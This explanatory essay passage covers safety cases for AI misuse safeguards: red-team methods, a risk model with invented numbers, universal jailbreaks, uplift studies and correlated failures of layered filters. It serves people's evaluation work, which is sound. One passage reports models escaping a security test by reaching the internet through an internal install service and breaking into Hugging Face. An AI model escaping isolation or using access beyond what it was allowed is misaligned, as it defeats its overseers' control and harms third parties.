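| The red team's results don't flatter the safeguards | Testers are more skilled than novices, have at least the same resources and earn more for breaking in | The test requests may differ from real ones |
| The risk model doesn't underestimate the harm | Expert judgement | The experts may share a mistake |
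| The developer will act within a month of seeing a problem | Written procedures | Commercial pressure may cause delay |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written procedures | A faulty update may switch one off |

The red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Each answer gets a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model), and each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent. Constant bans would interrupt the test, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds the time it takes to get a new one to their time spent. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

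The developer then puts the combined curves into a risk model. Let $a$ be the number of attempts to cause harm each year and $D$ the average damage from a successful one. Let $p(t)$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time $t$ on it, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of how long attackers keep going. The expected harm per year is

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

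The model treats safeguards purely as a delay. Suppose an attacker would make $Q$ requests a day to an unguarded model, and getting $r$ requests past the safeguards takes extra time $E(r)$. Then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q).$$

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes $E(r)$ longer. The risk that the model adds is $R$ with the guarded model minus $R$ with no model at all. (The published formula for the case with no model uses the curve for the unguarded one, apparently by misprint.)

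If the added risk is above $T$, the developer doesn't release the model. After release, the red team keeps attacking, and can search social media and black markets for jailbreaks as a real attacker would. If the forecast rises towards $T$, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that defeated every safeguard at once. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross $T$, because each attacker still needed a long time to finish. They concede that a month is too long for harms that take only days, so the method probably suits biological weapons better than hacking.

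### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose attackers make ten year-long attempts each year, and each success does $1 billion of damage. An attempt has a 20% chance of success with an unguarded model and 0.25% with no model, and both chances grow with the square of the time spent. The red team needs four days with the guarded model to get the answers that an attacker could get in one day from the unguarded model. A year's work with the guarded model therefore achieves what three months would with the unguarded one.

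The chance of success with the guarded model is $20\% \times (1/4)^2$, or 1.25%. Expected harm is $125 million a year, compared with $25 million with no model, so the model adds $100 million. If the company has set its threshold at $150 million, it can release the model. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes and the rest stay the same:

| Change | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $100 million |
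| Twice as many attempts | $200 million |
| Twice the damage per success | $200 million |
| Getting past the safeguards takes half as long | $295 million |
| Attackers keep going for two years | $400 million |
| Attackers need a month to find one jailbreak, which then works on everything | $1.66 billion |

Any of these changes would take the company over its threshold, but the last matters far more than the others. The original estimate assumes that attackers spend extra time on every answer. If a single jailbreak keeps working, they spend extra time only once and have eleven months left to use the model freely.

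A short red-team exercise could easily make the more dangerous of two systems look safer. After three weeks, testers would have about five days' worth of answers from a system where every answer takes extra work, but none from the more dangerous system, which has a universal jailbreak that takes a month to find.

Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer updates its safeguards against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, so attackers must keep finding new ones. Their safety case relies heavily on the developer noticing jailbreaks and on the updates also stopping close variations. A developer using this method should test both, for example by giving testers slightly altered versions of a jailbreak it has just fixed.

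### Uplift studies

The success curves in this model also need evidence. The most direct source is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing the AI model working alone, people working with the model, and people with only ordinary tools such as web search. Testing the model alone shows whether people add anything to its answers or just pass them on.

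Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safer tasks that need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on a substitute task predicts performance on other similar tasks before anyone relies on the substitute. They also want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They found that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked control groups or used inconsistent methods.

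Small samples are a serious problem here. If 2 of 20 people succeed with web search and 6 of 20 succeed with the model, the success rate triples, but a gap at least this large would appear about 24% of the time even if the model made no difference. The company shouldn't conclude from such a study that the model is harmless either.

Vaccaro and colleagues report uplift as a ratio, which is easy to understand but can't be used directly in the risk model. A fivefold rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% adds far less harm than one from 10% to 50%. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign of a new ability. But with ten participants, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

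### When safeguards fail together

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defends the practice of layering several safeguards, known as defence in depth, but asks whether the layers share ways of failing. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent. In general, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

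where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\varphi$ is the correlation between failures. For these two filters, the result is $0.01 + 0.09\varphi$. If they always miss the same attacks, $\varphi$ is 1 and the second filter adds nothing.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven layers on one open-weight model under an adaptive attack. The layers' failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that researchers could measure, with $\varphi$ between 0.30 and 0.75. At these correlations, two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss between 3.7% and 7.8%.

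Many of these associations disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. This suggests that the layers failed together largely because some attacks are hard for any layer to stop. That is only slightly reassuring, since an attacker will choose the hard attacks. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and both filters stop all of them, while each filter independently misses 20% of the hard ones. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall and the pair misses 2%, but an attacker who sends only hard attacks gets 4% of them through.

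Designers can get very low estimates of the combined miss rate by assuming that layers fail independently. *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for government chatbots, multiplies the miss rates of four layers (30%, 15%, 20% and 5%) to get 0.045%. It also warns that several of the layers rely on understanding meaning and may fail on the same attacks. If every attack that beat the strongest layer also beat the others, 5% of attacks would get through, over 100 times the estimated rate.

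The correlation between layers' failures is hardest to measure when the safeguards are good. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that if a layer never fails, nobody can calculate how its failures correlate with another's. In one of its tests, a guard model blocked 96% of attacks, leaving so few failures that its measured correlations with other layers fell towards zero. These low correlations mainly meant that the attack was too weak to test the guard.

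Buying the filters from different companies may help, but doesn't guarantee that they'll fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* notes that researchers have measured correlated errors between language models from different vendors. Decades ago, Knight and Leveson showed that separately written versions of a program didn't fail independently either.

Even independent filters give less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If 1% of attacks beat both filters, an attacker who tries different attacks at random has an even chance of finding one that works within 69 attempts. An adaptive attacker who looks for weaknesses common to both may need fewer. The second filter is still worth having if it makes the search longer, as PIGuard seems to have done for Meta-SecAlign.

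*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) distinguishes redundancy, which means having several barriers, from functional independence, which means that the failure of one barrier doesn't make another much more likely to fail. OpenAI's barriers were redundant but not functionally independent in July 2026, when its own models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the models were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. They got past both barriers through one internal service for installing software, which they used to post messages to one another and to reach the internet.

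### When evidence adds up

Pieces of evidence can share a flaw. Suppose a clean benchmark result and a failed red-team attack are each five times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the chance that the system is unsafe starts at 50%, it falls to 17% after one result and 4% after both, provided the two tests don't tend to go wrong together. If the same automated judge scored both and can't recognise disguised answers, the chance may still be close to 17% after both. A second test is most useful when it would catch the most likely mistake in the first. In this case, people could read a sample of the replies that the judge passed.

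A proof and an attack can complement each other by covering different subclaims. The nerve-agent company could prove that every reply passes through the output filter, and hire a red team to find out whether the filter recognises instructions. It needs both, because an attacker would get through if either subclaim were false. But a safety case with many necessary subclaims is weaker than it may look. If it has five, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 59%.

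### Who should produce the evidence

Developers have the access and knowledge to produce most of the evidence, but they also want to release the model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that a developer may set out to demonstrate safety instead of finding out whether the system is safe. For instance, the developer might, without meaning to cheat, choose test tasks that are less likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

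Clymer and colleagues try to correct for this by giving contractors a bonus for breaking the safeguards, barring them from owning shares in the company, and dropping those who do much worse than other testers. Payment by the developer is therefore less of a problem when testers earn more by finding failures. The problem is greater if the developer chooses an evaluator each year, because it can quietly drop a harsh one. Concordia AI agreed its fee with DeepSeek in advance, which removes the incentive to please the developer within one test, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired for the next. A regulator could reduce that incentive by choosing the evaluator and charging the developer.

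Outsiders also depend on developers for access. An evaluator with an ordinary account can find jailbreaks, but can't check how the filters work or whether the tested version is the one on sale. A developer that can withdraw deeper access has influence over the evaluator even if it doesn't pay the evaluator. Lee and colleagues propose that the developer build the safety case, a government body or accredited third party check it, and a registry keep each approved version so that auditors can trace changes.

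Publishing everything would help attackers, but secrecy prevents readers from checking the case. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes keep study plans in a restricted register and review them before data collection begins. That would stop a developer from changing what it measures after seeing the results, without revealing dangerous details to the public.

### What the rules asked for in late 2026

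A company can comply with the EU's code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and still have weak evidence about adaptive attackers, because neither sets a minimum number of red-team hours or a maximum attack success rate. The EU code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The California law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an attempt to satisfy both sets of rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance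 Framework for enterprises*, the framework covers risk tiers, monitoring requirements and incident response, and counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

Congress hasn't made safeguard testing mandatory. In September 2026 OpenAI asked it to require testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI also backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Federal testers at CAISI examine some models, including Fable 5, but the order against Fable 5 showed that the government can act on a jailbreak report without publishing what evidence it would accept.

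OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before releasing models with "High" dangerous capabilities, and during development of models with "Critical" ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power.

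OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, applies this approach to research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient. The policy relies on training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what it does. It also commits OpenAI to investigating safeguard failures even if they cause no harm, and lets any employee propose an incident for publication.

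OpenAI's main addition is that it now asks for evidence long before customers can use a model. The company still judges that evidence itself, with oversight from a board committee and outside tests of its most capable models. On 30 November it proposed that all leading developers show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass its first check, which covers how well people can monitor the model.

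### Confirmation bias and false precision

Critics worry that writing a safety case encourages people to collect support for a conclusion they have already reached. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* develops the usual reply, which is to have people challenge the case and to record every doubt along with the response. This helps only if their objections can change the outcome. A developer could name in advance the results that would stop a release, and have people who don't report to the product team write the rebuttals. The same bias would exist without a written case, but outsiders would have less to criticise.

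The other common complaint is false precision. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, nearly all of which depend on expert judgement. In the invented example, if the number of attempts and the damage per success could each be three times higher or lower, the added harm could be anywhere from $11 million to $900 million. That range includes the company's threshold, so the $100 million figure can't justify a release by itself. One answer is to choose cautious values throughout, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason.

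The model is more reliable for comparing safeguards, because some of the worst uncertainties cancel out. In the example, halving the time needed to get past the filters roughly triples the added harm, whether there are three attempts a year or thirty. A company unsure about its $150 million threshold could still learn that slowing attackers down is worth more than a more precise benchmark score.
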